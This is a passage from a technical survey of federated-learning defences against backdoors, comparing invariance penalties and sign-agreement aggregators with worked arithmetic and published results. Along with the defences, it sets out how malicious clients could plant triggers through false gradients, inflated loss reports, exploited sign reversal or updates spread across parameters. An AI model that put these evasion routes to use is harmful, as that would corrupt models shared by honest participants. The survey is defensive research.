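2. Each client runs its inputs through a feature extractor and sends the server the resulting vectors, together with the labels.
3. The server applies a classifier to the vectors, calculates each client's loss and penalty, and adds them up.
4. The server returns the gradient of this total, and the clients use it to adjust the extractor.

A malicious client can no longer skip the penalty, but it can send vectors that no real input would produce, with any labels, and the server has no inputs to check them against. The published pseudocode also has no averaging step, and it starts each client from the extractor weights left by the previous client's update. Taken literally, it would pass one client's altered extractor directly to the next client.

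Francis and colleagues tested CausalFed on three image tasks. For the coloured digits, two clients had 2,000 images each, and colour again predicted the label well in training but poorly in the test. The other two tasks used rotated images of digits and clothing. The clients' images were rotated by between 0° and 60°, and the server's test images by 75° and 90°. A second version of CausalFed replaced the invariance penalty with random matching, which pairs examples from different clients and penalises the distance between their vectors.

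| Task | Federated averaging: training / test | Invariance penalty: training / test | Random matching: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 80.3% / 11% | 59.3% / 60.3% | 60.4% / 65.6% |
| Rotated digits | 85.2% / 82.7% | 80.2% / 89.1% | 79.8% / 90.2% |
| Rotated clothing | 81.4% / 72% | 71.5% / 73.9% | 72.1% / 74.6% |

The gain is large on coloured digits but only about 2 points on rotated clothing. On rotated digits, both versions of CausalFed were about 9 to 10 points more accurate at unseen angles than at the angles they trained on. The paper does not explain this puzzling result.

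Francis and colleagues tested CausalFed against two backdoors. One attack changed the colour of the top-left pixel and gave the images false labels. The other labelled a 7 rotated by 15° as a 0. They report in an appendix that CausalFed showed "better resilience" than federated averaging in both cases, but they don't give attack success rates, clean accuracy under attack or the number of malicious clients. Without those figures, a reader cannot rule out that CausalFed resisted the trigger because it learned less overall, as its lower training accuracy suggests.

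### A game between clients

In *FL Games* (Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), clients exchange predictors instead of data. Each client has its own predictor, and the finished model averages all of them. Each client trains only its own predictor, trying to lower the averaged model's loss on its own data. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no client can lower its loss by changing its predictor alone. In one version, the predictors work directly on the input. In the other, they work on a shared representation, which is updated every second round with averaged gradients from the clients.

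The one-weight model illustrates how this could suppress a trigger. Suppose each of the ten clients has its own weight between −5 and 5, and the model uses the average of these weights. The best average for the two malicious clients is 2. If the trigger is noise for the eight honest clients, the best average for them is 0.

With small gradient steps, the average first moves exactly as in ordinary training and settles near 0.345. But the individual weights keep drifting apart, because the malicious clients still push theirs up and the honest clients still push theirs down. Once the malicious weights reach the limit of 5, they can't rise further, and the honest clients pull the average down to 0. Without the limit, the average would stay at 0.345, so in this model the limit removes the trigger. If training stops before the average reaches 0, the trigger still has some weight.

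If the trigger is always 0 in honest data, the honest clients' weights never change. The malicious clients' weights rise to 5 and the average rises to 1. Only the limit keeps the average below 2. The game does better against a veto, in which one client reverses a useful feature. That client's weight falls to −5, the other nine rise to about 2.8, and the average stays at 2, whereas IRMv1 with $\lambda = 10$ reduced it to 0.09.

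Neural predictors need not behave like single weights, but a similar conflict arises between them. Gupta and colleagues describe how, on coloured digits, the client with the stronger link between colour and label learns a predictor that favours the link, while the other client's predictor opposes it. They suggest that this conflict explains why accuracy oscillates in earlier game-based training, which makes it hard to decide when to stop. To address this, they have each client also respond to its opponents' past predictors. With five stored predictors per client, accuracy oscillated about every 50 rounds instead of at every step.

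On the coloured digits, federated averaging reached 12.5% test accuracy and the eight variants of the game reached 64% to 68%. Gupta and colleagues conclude that none of the variants relies on the spurious feature, but their results cast doubt on this. A model that ignored colour would be about equally accurate on training and test images, but all eight variants were 3 to 15 points more accurate on the test images. Because colour agrees with the label in training and mostly contradicts it in the test, this gap suggests that the models treated a colour as evidence against the label it accompanied in training.

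On a version of CIFAR-10 with black patches as the spurious feature, the best variant reached 52.1% accuracy. The best possible accuracy was 75%, as it was for the coloured digits. If this task also has two labels, 52.1% is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The algorithm relies on every client to send the predictor it trained. Honest clients train against whatever predictors they receive, so a false one influences them directly. The algorithm does not limit a predictor's size or check whether it fits its owner's data. An attacker also receives every honest client's predictor, which could help it design a false one.

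### Matching gradients

Guo and colleagues wanted a method that sends only quantities the size of model parameters. They start from the disagreement between clients' best classifiers on the same representation, which is zero when the representation is invariant. No client can compute this disagreement alone. But if each client takes one gradient step from the shared classifier, the difference between two clients' predictions is, to first order, at most proportional to the difference between their gradients. Their method, FedIIR, therefore penalises differences between gradients.

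At the start of a round, each selected client computes the gradient $g_i$ of its loss with respect to the classifier, the last layers of the network, over all its data. The server averages these gradients into $\bar g$ and sends the average back. Each client then trains locally on

$$F_i(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\| g_i(w) - \bar g \big\|^2$$

and returns an ordinary update. Since a few clients give a noisy average, the server smooths $\bar g$ over rounds. *Implicit Gradient Alignment in Distributed and Federated Learning (2021)* had earlier encouraged clients' gradients to align. It generalised better than federated averaging on handwritten characters when clients' data differed, though its main setting was difficult to tune.

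In the one-weight model, if the trigger is noise on honest clients, the gradients of malicious and honest clients differ by at least about 0.3 at every weight. The network can therefore remove this gap only by changing the representation so that the trigger no longer reaches the classifier, which is what the method is meant to achieve. If the trigger is always 0 on honest clients, however, all the gradients are 0, and so match, once the weight reaches 2. FedIIR then accepts the trigger for the same reason that invariant risk minimisation does.

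Guo and colleagues tested FedIIR on four image collections, hiding one domain at a time.

| Setting | Federated averaging | FedIIR |
|---|---|---|
| Each training domain is one client, all take part | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| 50 clients, 3 or 5 per round | 71.3% | 77.0% |

Invariance may not explain all of the second gain. Training stopped after 100 rounds, and FedIIR learned faster than the other methods, particularly in the first 50. Federated averaging may have had too few rounds when only 3 of 50 clients took part in each. FedIIR is also sensitive to $\gamma$. It did better than federated averaging with values from 0.0001 to 0.01, but worse with 0.1.

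A client can easily distort the comparison by reporting a false gradient. Suppose the server picks three clients, and the two honest ones report a gradient of +0.1 for one parameter. If the third reports −0.5, the average is −0.1, and the penalty pulls the honest clients towards a gradient with the wrong sign. Smoothing carries part of the false report into later rounds. The attacker can also ignore the penalty in its own training.

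*Reducing Spurious Correlation for Federated Domain Generalization* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2024) applies the same comparison to features. In its method, FedCD, each client learns a mask, a set of numbers that multiply the network's features and can weaken some of them. Every value in the mask starts at 1. Each client sends the server the gradient of its loss with respect to the mask, and the server returns the average of these gradients for the next round. Training penalises the squared distance between each client's gradient and that average.

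The derivation of this penalty changes a coefficient without justification. The result is still sound, because the average of the squared distances equals the variance of the gradients across clients, which the penalty is meant to reduce.

FedCD also replaces the usual averaging weights with weights chosen to make the product of weight and training loss as equal as possible across clients, which favours clients with low losses. Clients report these losses themselves, and the server cannot check them. If two of three equally sized clients honestly report losses of 0.5 and an attacker falsely reports 0.01, the attacker's share of the average rises from 33% to about 52% at the strongest setting the paper tried.

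On the PACS images, with three clients that each held one style, FedCD averaged 85.1% accuracy on the hidden style, compared with 82.3% for federated averaging. The mask alone gave 84.8%, so the new weights added little. In object detection for driving, the average score rose from 39.5% to 44.9% when the hidden domain was a whole dataset, and from 40.8% to 42.9% when it was a type of scene. Ma and colleagues report results from the best settings they tried, which may overstate these gains.

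### Features that help only one client

The methods so far look for features that work for every client. Tang and colleagues object that this also removes features that are useful to only one client. Beak shape, for example, might separate water birds from land birds among the species in one region but not in another. An invariance constraint across clients would remove it, just as it would remove a misleading background.

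Local training after the shared training does not help clients learn invariant features. On coloured digits, the distributed version of invariant risk minimisation had a worst-case accuracy of 46.4%. This fell to 14.3% after each client fine-tuned the model on its own data, because each client had only one environment and the models relied on colour again.

FedSDR, a method by Tang and colleagues, finds spurious features, which they call shortcuts, before it learns invariant ones. Clients first train a shared extractor to favour features whose relation to the label differs between environments. They send the server their versions of this extractor and a classifier for each environment they hold, and the server averages them. Each client then trains a private model on its own data, with a penalty if the model's features vary together with the shortcuts among examples with the same label.

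| Method | Coloured digits: worst / average | WaterBird: worst / average | PACS: worst / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 3.4% / 51.0% | 54.1% / 68.0% | 41.7% / 47.7% |
| Distributed invariant risk minimisation | 46.4% / 49.1% | 60.4% / 68.6% | 46.4% / 50.8% |
| FedIIR | 47.3% / 48.4% | 61.2% / 70.9% | 47.0% / 51.6% |
| FedSDR | 53.9% / 55.6% | 65.3% / 73.2% | 52.1% / 56.2% |

The coloured digits have two labels, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The two strict methods had stable accuracy there, but only at the level of guessing, which fits the complaint that they discard too much. FedSDR was only a few points better. Its advantage on WaterBird is more convincing, although it depended on the strength of the penalty. Worst-case accuracy was 65.3% at the best setting, 57.6% with a slightly weaker penalty and 48.3% with a much stronger one.

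FedSDR limits what an attacker can do, although Tang and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. Honest clients train their private models from scratch on their own data, so the server never averages a malicious predictor into them. Malicious clients can influence only the shared shortcut extractor, but they could still train it to respond to a useful feature, which honest clients would then suppress. Keeping the private models separate also means that clients no longer pool what they learn about useful features.

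The theory behind FedSDR does not cover attackers. It assumes that a shortcut has the same distribution on all clients, given the label and environment. A trigger breaks this assumption if malicious clients claim to belong to the same environment as honest ones, and the server has to rely on the environments that clients report.

In *Causality Inspired Federated Learning for OOD Generalization*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) share Tang and colleagues' concern. They train an extractor to find every feature that causes the label on any client, and then drop those that are inactive for a given input. Because the method accepts features that few clients have, an attacker could exploit it unless it can distinguish the attacker's trigger from a cause of the label.

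### Newer methods and missing tests

The main experiments on FL Games, FedIIR, FedCD and FedSDR include no malicious clients. Francis and colleagues ran a brief backdoor test, but no later study, including work from 2025 and 2026, appears to have tested these methods against a trigger.

*Invariant Federated Learning for Edge Intelligence (2025)* combines an invariance penalty with a strategy for letting clients exit, but it is designed for varied data and slow devices. *Every Client Is an Environment (2026)* relies on spurious effects cancelling out between clients. Its test added an artificial spurious feature to traffic data from 30 simulated clients. The strength of the feature on client $k$ was $c_k = \bar c + \delta r_k$, where $r_k$ was +1 on half the clients and −1 on the rest. When the common part $\bar c$ was 0, the shared model hardly used the feature. A trigger does not cancel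 this way. If it has strength 1 on two of ten clients and 0 on the others, its average strength is 0.2.

Other recent papers do consider attackers but do not look for invariant features. In *Byzantine Resilient Federated Multi-Task Representation Learning (2025)*, clients share a representation but keep their own final layers. The server uses the geometric median or Krum to combine the clients' versions of the shared representation. The paper reports that learning was robust to attack in experiments on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST.

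Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar design in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*. When all clients share one model, differences among honest clients add a permanent term to the error bound, which is the floor described earlier. They prove a bound without this term for a design in which each client has its own final layer. The bound measures how accurately the method recovers the honest clients' parameters, and does not show that a trigger would fail.

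### Cost, privacy and lies compared

The methods differ greatly in how much clients send and who sees it.

| Method | Extra communication | What others can see | What a lying client can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 on each client | None | Ordinary updates | Its own penalty |
| CausalFed | A vector and a label for every example | Labels and representations, seen by the server | The data behind the server's penalty |
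| FL Games | Every client's predictor, copied to all others | Predictors, seen by all clients | What honest clients train against |
| FedIIR | A classifier gradient and its average, in an extra exchange | Classifier gradients, seen by the server | The target that honest gradients should match |
| FedCD | A mask gradient, its average and a training loss | Mask gradients and losses, seen by the server | The target and its own weight in the average |
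| FedSDR | A classifier per environment; the shortcut extractor replaces the usual model | Shortcut models and environment membership | Which features honest clients suppress |

Communication grows fastest in FL Games, where ten clients need 90 copies of predictors per exchange and 1,000 clients need 999,000. Gupta and colleagues tested it with at most ten clients. In CausalFed, communication grows with the amount of data. With vectors of 512 numbers, a client with 1,000 examples sends 512,000 numbers. FedCD adds little communication, since a mask on the 512 final features of the network it uses needs only 512 numbers.

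CausalFed reveals the most to the server, because it sends the label of every example. Francis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose that the server instead give every client a small public dataset to use as a second environment. Each client then applies the penalty itself and sends only a model, but the server must again trust it to do so. They also report that an attack that guesses whether a record was in the training data was 56.9% accurate on coloured digits with CausalFed, compared with 79.2% with federated averaging. That test measures what another client can infer from the model, not what the server receives directly.

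FedIIR could work with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the sum of the gradients. This would keep honest clients' gradients private, but it would also hide any false gradient from the server. If the server can see individual gradients, it could replace their average with a median. However, medians become unreliable when honest clients differ, and these methods can learn from comparing clients only if the clients differ. A defence can also compare only the signs of the updates, so that a client gains nothing by exaggerating the size of its update.

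## How does keeping only the updates most clients agree on block a trigger?

A server can compare the signs of clients' updates one parameter at a time. It raises a parameter if nearly all the updates would raise it, and leaves the parameter unchanged if the signs are divided. A few malicious clients therefore can't train a trigger into the model unless enough honest updates happen to have the same signs as theirs.

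### The AND-mask

The idea comes from training on one machine. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Explanations That Are Hard to Vary*, give the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has red arrows showing the solutions, and the other has handwritten solutions. A learner can solve every puzzle in both books by following the arrows and the handwriting, but this doesn't help with a third book.

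Averaging gradients permits this patchwork because a pattern found in only one environment still contributes to the average. Parascandolo and colleagues compare averaging to a logical OR and look for something closer to a logical AND. They start from the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For gradients of 0.01 and 1, the ordinary average is 0.505 and the geometric mean is 0.1. If one gradient is 0, the geometric mean is also 0. But it has no clear meaning when the gradients have different signs, and a single zero would stop all training in that direction.

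Their AND-mask therefore keeps the ordinary average and decides only whether to use it. Let $N$ be the number of clients in a round, each serving as an environment, and let $u_{i,j}$ be client $i$'s update to parameter $j$. The sign agreement for that parameter is

$$A_j = \left| \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \operatorname{sign}(u_{i,j}) \right| .$$

The server applies the average if $A_j$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise leaves the parameter unchanged. $A_j$ has the same formula as the invariance score for features, with updates in place of the relation between feature and label. If no update is exactly zero, a threshold of 0.6 requires at least 80% of the clients' updates to have the same sign, because 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

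The mask removes noise well. If signs are random and the threshold is 0.6, a parameter passes 10.9% of the time with 10 environments, 1.2% with 20 and about one time in a billion with 100. Parascandolo and colleagues prove that the mask shrinks random gradients exponentially as environments are added, whereas averaging only divides their squared size by the number of environments. The exponential rate needs a threshold well above zero, because a bare majority is easy to reach by chance.

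Another experiment tested the mask on false labels by shuffling a quarter of the labels in CIFAR-10 and treating every image as its own environment. With ordinary training, the network memorised the false labels, and its test accuracy peaked early and then fell. With the mask, the network mostly ignored them, and its test accuracy rose slowly but steadily. This is encouraging for a defence against backdoors, but an attacker's false labels are harder to remove because they all push the network in the same direction, while shuffled labels push it in many.

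Parascandolo and colleagues thought the AND-mask was unlikely to be practical for every application. One reason is that parameters left unchanged in most rounds take longer to train.

### A softer mask for honest clients

*Gradient-Masked Federated Optimization* (Tenison, Francis and Rish, 2021) applied the AND-mask to federated clients by adding a masked update at the server. *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning* (Tenison, Sreeramadas and colleagues, 2022) then softened the mask. The server applies the full average if agreement reaches the threshold and otherwise multiplies the average by the agreement, so a parameter with an agreement of 0.2 moves a fifth as far as under plain averaging.

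The softer mask was meant to speed up training. On MNIST with label skew, the original mask reached about the same accuracy as the soft one but needed more communication rounds. The best threshold tested was 0.4. The paper describes this as 60% of clients pointing in the dominant direction, but the correct figure is 70%.

Gradient-masked averaging was designed for honest clients whose data differ, and it usually raised accuracy slightly. Accuracy rose from 51.7% to 53.8% with CIFAR-100 split unevenly among 100 clients, and from 86.8% to 89.2% on coloured digits with both label and feature skew and ten clients. But on handwritten characters from 3,000 clients, with 10 taking part per round, plain averaging did better by 0.6 points.

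The trade-off is clearer in a test where only two of ten clients took part in a round. With two clients, agreement is either 0 or 1 when neither update is zero, so the soft mask behaves like the original one. After one round, accuracy on the two clients' own data was 86.7% with the mask and 89.6% with plain averaging. On the other eight clients' data, it was 75.8% with the mask and 71.6% with plain averaging. The mask discarded some of what was useful only to the clients that took part.

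A soft mask delays a trigger that honest clients never see, but doesn't block it. In the earlier ten-client federation with full local training, the two malicious clients brought the trigger's weight past 1 in the fourth round. The soft mask multiplies each of those steps by 0.2, so the weight doesn't pass 1 until the 17th round. It still approaches 2, because no update lowers it.

### Adding a trimmed mean

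Wang and colleagues return to the hard mask and combine it with a trimmed mean. For each parameter, their invariant aggregator works as follows:

1. The server computes the sign agreement across the clients in the round.
2. If the agreement is below $\tau$, the server leaves the parameter unchanged.
3. Otherwise, the server discards a share $\beta$ of the updates from each end, the largest and the smallest, and applies the average of the rest.

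The rule counts every client equally, so a malicious client cannot gain influence by claiming to hold more examples.

The two parts protect against different attacks. The table shows one parameter in a round with ten clients, two of them malicious. A positive update to this parameter strengthens the trigger. The threshold is 0.6, and the trimmed mean discards the two highest and two lowest updates.

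| Honest updates | Malicious updates | Agreement | Mask, then plain average | Trimmed mean alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 from all eight | +0.50 each | 0.6 | +0.076 | −0.030 | −0.030 |
| +0.09, −0.10, +0.07, −0.08, +0.05, −0.06, +0.04, −0.05 | +0.10 each | 0.2 | 0 | +0.023 | 0 |
| +0.03 from six, −0.03 from two | +0.10 each | 0.6 | +0.032 | +0.030 | +0.030 |

In the first row, the honest clients agree, so the parameter passes the mask. But the mask uses only the signs of the updates, so two very large malicious updates are enough to reverse the average. The trimmed mean prevents this by discarding those two updates.

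The second row comes from the earlier comparison of averages and medians, where trimming fails because the honest updates nearly cancel. The mask blocks the parameter because six clients' updates go one way and four go the other. Wang and colleagues also found in their tests that neither part stopped the attack on its own.

Both parts fail in the third row. Six honest updates happen to have the same sign as the malicious ones, and the server cannot distinguish this from real agreement.

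The first row also shows why a stricter mask is not always safer. When a trigger is noise on honest clients and has already gained some weight, all the honest updates push it down while the malicious ones push it up. The agreement is then 0.6 in this federation. With a threshold of 0.7, the server would leave the parameter unchanged, and the backdoor would survive because the honest clients could not undo it. (The 2022 version of Wang and colleagues' paper puts the agreement in this situation at 0.8 or more, but that counts only the honest clients and does not subtract the malicious ones.)

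### When honest signs are random

In a flat direction, honest clients' gradients are close to zero, so sampling noise can decide their signs. Suppose both malicious updates are positive and each of eight honest updates is equally likely to be positive or negative, giving $2^8 = 256$ equally likely patterns of honest signs.

With a threshold of 0.6, a parameter passes in the trigger's direction if at least eight of the ten updates are positive. Six or more of the honest ones must therefore be positive, which happens in

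$$\binom{8}{6} + \binom{8}{7} + \binom{8}{8} = 28 + 8 + 1 = 37$$

patterns, or 14.5% of the time. The parameter passes in the opposite direction in only one pattern, when all eight honest updates are negative. In the other 218 patterns, it doesn't move. So the mask blocks most rounds, but nearly every round it lets through helps the attacker.

This count includes patterns where the agreement is exactly 0.6, because the 2022 version lets a parameter through at the threshold. The definition in the published version requires agreement above the threshold, so at least seven honest updates have to be positive, and the trigger gets through in only 9 of the 256 patterns. The drop is large because there are so few clients.

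Trimming limits the damage in rounds that pass the mask. Suppose the honest updates are +0.01 or −0.01 at random, and the malicious ones are +0.50. Plain averaging moves the parameter towards the trigger by 0.1 per round on average. A trimmed mean alone reduces this to 0.0032, and adding the mask reduces it to 0.0014. The trimmed mean accounts for most of the reduction in this example because the updates left after trimming are no larger than the honest clients' noise.

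More clients make the mask much more effective. If a fifth of them are malicious, a parameter with random honest signs passes in the trigger's direction 3.8% of the time with 20 clients and 0.0004% with 100. The trimmed mean alone does not improve this way. With 100 clients, it still moves the parameter by about 0.0033 per round because it discards negative honest updates to balance the malicious ones. All these figures assume that honest signs are independent. If something leads honest clients to push the parameter up together, such as another feature that uses it, the trigger passes much more often.

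### When honest updates are exactly zero

If no honest client has the trigger in its data and the parameter serves no other purpose, all eight honest updates are exactly 0. The sum of the signs is then 2, and the agreement is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, the server leaves the parameter at zero in every round.

Invariant risk minimisation accepts this trigger, as shown earlier, but the mask blocks it because it divides the agreement by the total number of clients, so a client with a zero update counts against the change. In this model, the trigger's weight stays at 0 instead of rising to 2.

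The trimmed mean would also stop this attack if it discarded at least as many updates from each end as there are malicious clients, because the two largest values are the malicious ones and the rest are 0. The mask matters more when honest updates are small and noisy.

Exact zeros are common in a linear model when the trigger feature is missing from the data, but less common in a neural network, where each parameter contributes to many features. An honest client's update might be 0.0000001 because of an unrelated feature. Under the sign function, this counts as much as a large update, so eight such values can turn a certain block into a 14.5% chance, as calculated above, that the malicious update gets through.

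### Choosing the threshold and the trim

A server that wants the mask itself to block a missing trigger has to set the threshold above the malicious share $\rho$, which is the agreement that malicious clients produce alone. But it also has to let honest clients train the model. If all honest clients agree and all malicious clients oppose them, the agreement is $1 - 2\rho$, and with a higher threshold the attackers could freeze any parameter. The threshold therefore has to satisfy

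$$\rho < \tau \le 1 - 2\rho ,$$

which is possible only if fewer than a third of the clients are malicious. If a fifth are, the range runs from just above 0.2 to 0.6. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may have little reason to freeze useful features, but nothing in the rule prevents it.

The threshold and the trim share are also best chosen together. If $\tau$ is at least $1 - 2\beta$, then for any parameter that passes the mask, at most a share $\beta$ of the updates can have the minority sign, and the trimmed mean discards all of them. The result therefore can't have the minority's sign, however large the minority's updates are. For example, with ten clients, a threshold of 0.6 and a trim share of 0.2, a parameter passes only if at least eight updates have the same sign, and the server discards the two lowest and the two highest.

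An attacker can therefore move a parameter in the trigger's direction only if enough honest signs agree with the malicious ones. Let $N'$ be the number of malicious clients, and let $q$ be the probability that an honest update has the trigger's sign. If no updates are zero and honest signs are independent, the probability that the trigger passes at $\tau = 1 - 2\beta$ is the binomial tail

$$\sum_{i=(1-\beta)N - N'}^{N-N'} \binom{N-N'}{i}\, q^{\,i}\,(1-q)^{N-N'-i} ,$$

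assuming that $\beta N$ is a whole number. With 20 clients, of which 4 are malicious, and a trim share of 0.25, at least 11 of the 16 honest updates must have the trigger's sign. This happens 10.5% of the time if honest signs are random. If the opposing gradient is a tenth as large as the noise, $q$ is 0.46 and the probability is 5.7%. If the opposing gradient is as large as the noise, $q$ is 0.16 and the probability is about 3 in a million.

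In the published version of Wang and colleagues' paper, Theorems 10 and 11 express the guarantees as sums of probabilities, but the sums omit the binomial coefficients, which count the ways to choose a given number of clients. Without them, the formula in Theorem 10 can exceed 1, so it is not a valid probability. It gives about 1.71 with 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, a trim share of 0.25 and $p = 0.01$, where $p$ is the theorem's probability for a single client. The underlying argument about signs still holds, but the printed formula does not give a reliable estimate of the risk.

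Theorem 10 also sets the threshold to $1 - 2\beta$, which no experiment in the paper does. With the trim share $\beta = 0.25$ used throughout, the threshold would be 0.5. The experiments on tweets and phishing emails used 0.6, which is stricter, so the argument about signs still applies. The experiment on CIFAR-10 used 0.2, which is looser. With 20 clients, a parameter passes at 0.2 if 12 updates have one sign and 8 the other. The trimmed mean then removes 5 updates from each end, leaving up to 3 from the minority. If these are large enough, they determine the sign of the result.

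At this threshold, a parameter with random honest signs has a majority in the trigger's direction about 60% of the time if agreement exactly at the threshold passes, and 40% if it doesn't. Any success on CIFAR-10 therefore needs an explanation other than Theorem 10. Honest signs may have been far from random in the parameters that mattered, or the small steps left by the trimmed mean may not have added up to a working backdoor.

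The 2022 version has two different theorems, one about each part of the defence, and both have problems. The theorem about the trimmed mean requires the share of updates trimmed from each end to be at least eight times the share of clients that are malicious. The trimmed share can't exceed half, so the theorem applies only if fewer than one client in 16 is malicious, and every main experiment had a higher proportion than that.

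The other theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that the mask blocks a parameter change that most honest clients agree on. It includes the binomial coefficients, but its count of dissenting clients starts too high. With 20 clients, 4 of them malicious, and a threshold of 0.2, five honest dissenters can be enough to block the change, but the theorem counts only cases with eight or more. If each honest update has a 10% chance of having the wrong sign, and its mean is three times its standard deviation, the theorem's limit is 0.03%, while the actual probability can be about 1.7%. The theorem therefore understates how often the defence can block useful updates.

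### Reversing contested updates, or putting them to a vote

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, use the same count of signs, but their server applies the average with its sign reversed on any parameter where the absolute sum of the signs falls below a threshold. They reason that malicious and honest updates will disagree on at least some parameters, and that moving against the average there raises the attacker's loss. The method can recover from an average that the attacker already controls, whereas a mask can only ignore it.

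But reversal can also help the attacker. Wang and colleagues give the example of a low-agreement parameter for which a malicious client sends −0.1, but the average is still +0.5. The attack has failed at this point, but the server then reverses the sign and applies −0.5.

In the one-weight model, the rule has a further problem when the trigger is always 0 on honest clients. The agreement is 0.2 in every round, so the server always reverses the malicious updates. With one gradient step per round, the trigger's weight falls to −0.10, −0.21 and −0.33 in the first three rounds and keeps falling. Each reversal pushes the weight further from the malicious clients' optimum, which makes their next updates larger. With two labels, a large negative weight is a backdoor for the other label, so an attacker who knows the rule could train its clients on the opposite of the label it wants.

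Ozdayi and colleagues prove that training converges under their rule, provided each parameter has less than a 25% chance of falling below the threshold. In the example with eight random honest signs, the chance is 85%. Their bound also includes a term that does not shrink with more rounds of training. Where honest clients disagree, reversal is riskier than masking because the server undoes useful learning instead of postponing it.

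Majority-vote sign descent is simpler still. Each client sends only the sign of its update to each parameter, and the server moves the parameter by a fixed step in the direction with more votes. The method was developed to reduce communication, since a sign takes one bit. A malicious client cannot gain influence by making its update larger, so in the first row of the table above the vote goes against the trigger by eight to two.

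However, the vote requires no minimum majority. If the eight honest updates are exactly zero, the two malicious clients win two to none, and the parameter moves as far as it would if all ten had agreed. If the honest signs are random, the malicious clients win 64% of rounds, lose 14% and tie in the rest. Ozdayi and colleagues found that majority voting was susceptible to backdoors, although it had been shown to resist attackers who send random or reversed signs to disrupt training.

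A server could also consider the size of updates when it measures agreement. *SAND-mask* (2021) does this for ordinary training, according to Tenison and colleagues. This could reduce the influence of tiny noisy updates, which count as full votes under the other rules, but it would also let malicious clients gain influence by sending larger updates.

### A parameter is not a feature

All these rules count signs separately for each parameter, but the defence depends on whether clients agree about a feature. In a linear model, each feature has its own weight, so agreement about a parameter is also agreement about a feature. Wang and colleagues' theorems connecting invariant features to sign agreement use such a model. The derivation of the AND-mask relies on a similar simplification, that each parameter affects the loss independently of the others. Parascandolo and colleagues cite evidence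 that this is roughly true of neural networks near the end of training. But a trigger gains weight throughout training and can depend on several parameters at once.

A small example shows how a trigger can pass even though every sign agrees. A model has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its weight on a useful feature is $a + b$, and its weight on the trigger is $a - b$. Eight honest clients all want to increase the useful feature's weight, and they send these updates:

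| Honest client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update to $a$ | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Update to $b$ | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Two malicious clients send 0.14 for $a$ and 0.06 for $b$, the same values as honest client 8. Every update is positive, so both parameters have an agreement of 1 and pass any mask. After the server discards the two highest and two lowest updates for each parameter, $a$ rises by 0.11 and $b$ by 0.09. The trigger's weight therefore rises by 0.02, more than the 0.016 it would gain under plain averaging.

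If the server had counted signs for $a - b$ instead, it would have found five positive, three negative and two zero. The agreement would have been 0.2, and a threshold of 0.6 would have blocked the change.

How much this matters depends on how a network stores the backdoor. In the earlier test with one malicious update, a small fraction of the parameters produced nearly all of the backdoor's effect. A defence that works parameter by parameter is more likely to block the trigger if it is concentrated like this and honest clients do not need the same parameters. When honest and malicious clients use the same parameters for different features, the server would have to count signs along the trigger's direction, which it can't do without knowing the trigger.

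## How well do invariance-based defences work in experiments?

The most direct evidence on how well sign counting works in neural networks comes from Wang and colleagues (2024), who tested the invariant aggregator on three tasks. The aggregator almost eliminated the backdoor in the photograph and phishing email tasks but only weakened it in the tweet task.

### Three tasks under attack

Each task had 100 clients. The attacker controlled 20 of them for photographs and emails and 10 for tweets, and its clients trained only on trigger examples. The server picked 20 clients per round, or 15 for tweets. In every task the trigger was something rare in honest data:

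- For CIFAR-10, it was the blue livery, with the label "truck". The network had already learned general visual features from other images.
- For Twitter, it was the name of a film director in a favourable tweet, with the label "negative".
- For phishing, it was an unusual value of one of the sender's 45 reputation scores, with the label "not phishing".

The table gives averages over three runs. It leaves out clean accuracy on phishing emails, which was 99.9% for every method.

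| Method | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | Twitter: clean accuracy | Twitter: attack success | Phishing: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 71.8% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Plain averaging | 67.9% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 44.0% | 99.9% |
| Krum | 14.0% | 27.5% | 57.9% | 76.6% | 99.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 54.1% | 92.3% | 72.7% | 65.6% | 99.9% |
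| Majority-vote sign descent | 30.1% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 66.7% |
| Limited update size and added noise | 45.4% | 82.8% | 66.7% | 37.4% | 99.9% |
| Trimmed mean alone | 68.7% | 51.2% | 72.8% | 64.0% | 99.9% |
| AND-mask alone | 67.2% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 49.3% | 99.9% |
| Invariant aggregator | 67.7% | 0.1% | 68.7% | 29.6% | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-10, majority voting also reduced attack success to zero, but the resulting model classified only 30.1% of ordinary photographs correctly. Of the methods in the table, only the invariant aggregator blocked the attack and produced a usable model.

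Twitter was much harder. Wang and colleagues describe the result there as a 41.7% reduction, but attack success fell by only 14.4 percentage points, or about a third. The 41.7% is the share of the attack's own effect that the defence removed. Even without an attack, the model labelled 9.5% of the trigger tweets negative by ordinary error, and the attack raised this to 44.0% under plain averaging. The calculation is therefore

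$$\frac{44.0 - 29.6}{44.0 - 9.5} = 0.417 .$$

Wang and colleagues suggest that sentiment offers few invariant features, because it depends on the whole sentence, whereas an object's shape remains a good clue in almost any photograph. They did not test this explanation separately.

On Twitter, most of the older defences made the attack more successful than plain averaging did. The attack's success rate was 44.0% with plain averaging, 64.0% with the trimmed mean and 76.6% with Krum. One possible reason is that the honest updates differed from one another, so trimming let the malicious ones determine the result, as in the earlier arithmetic.

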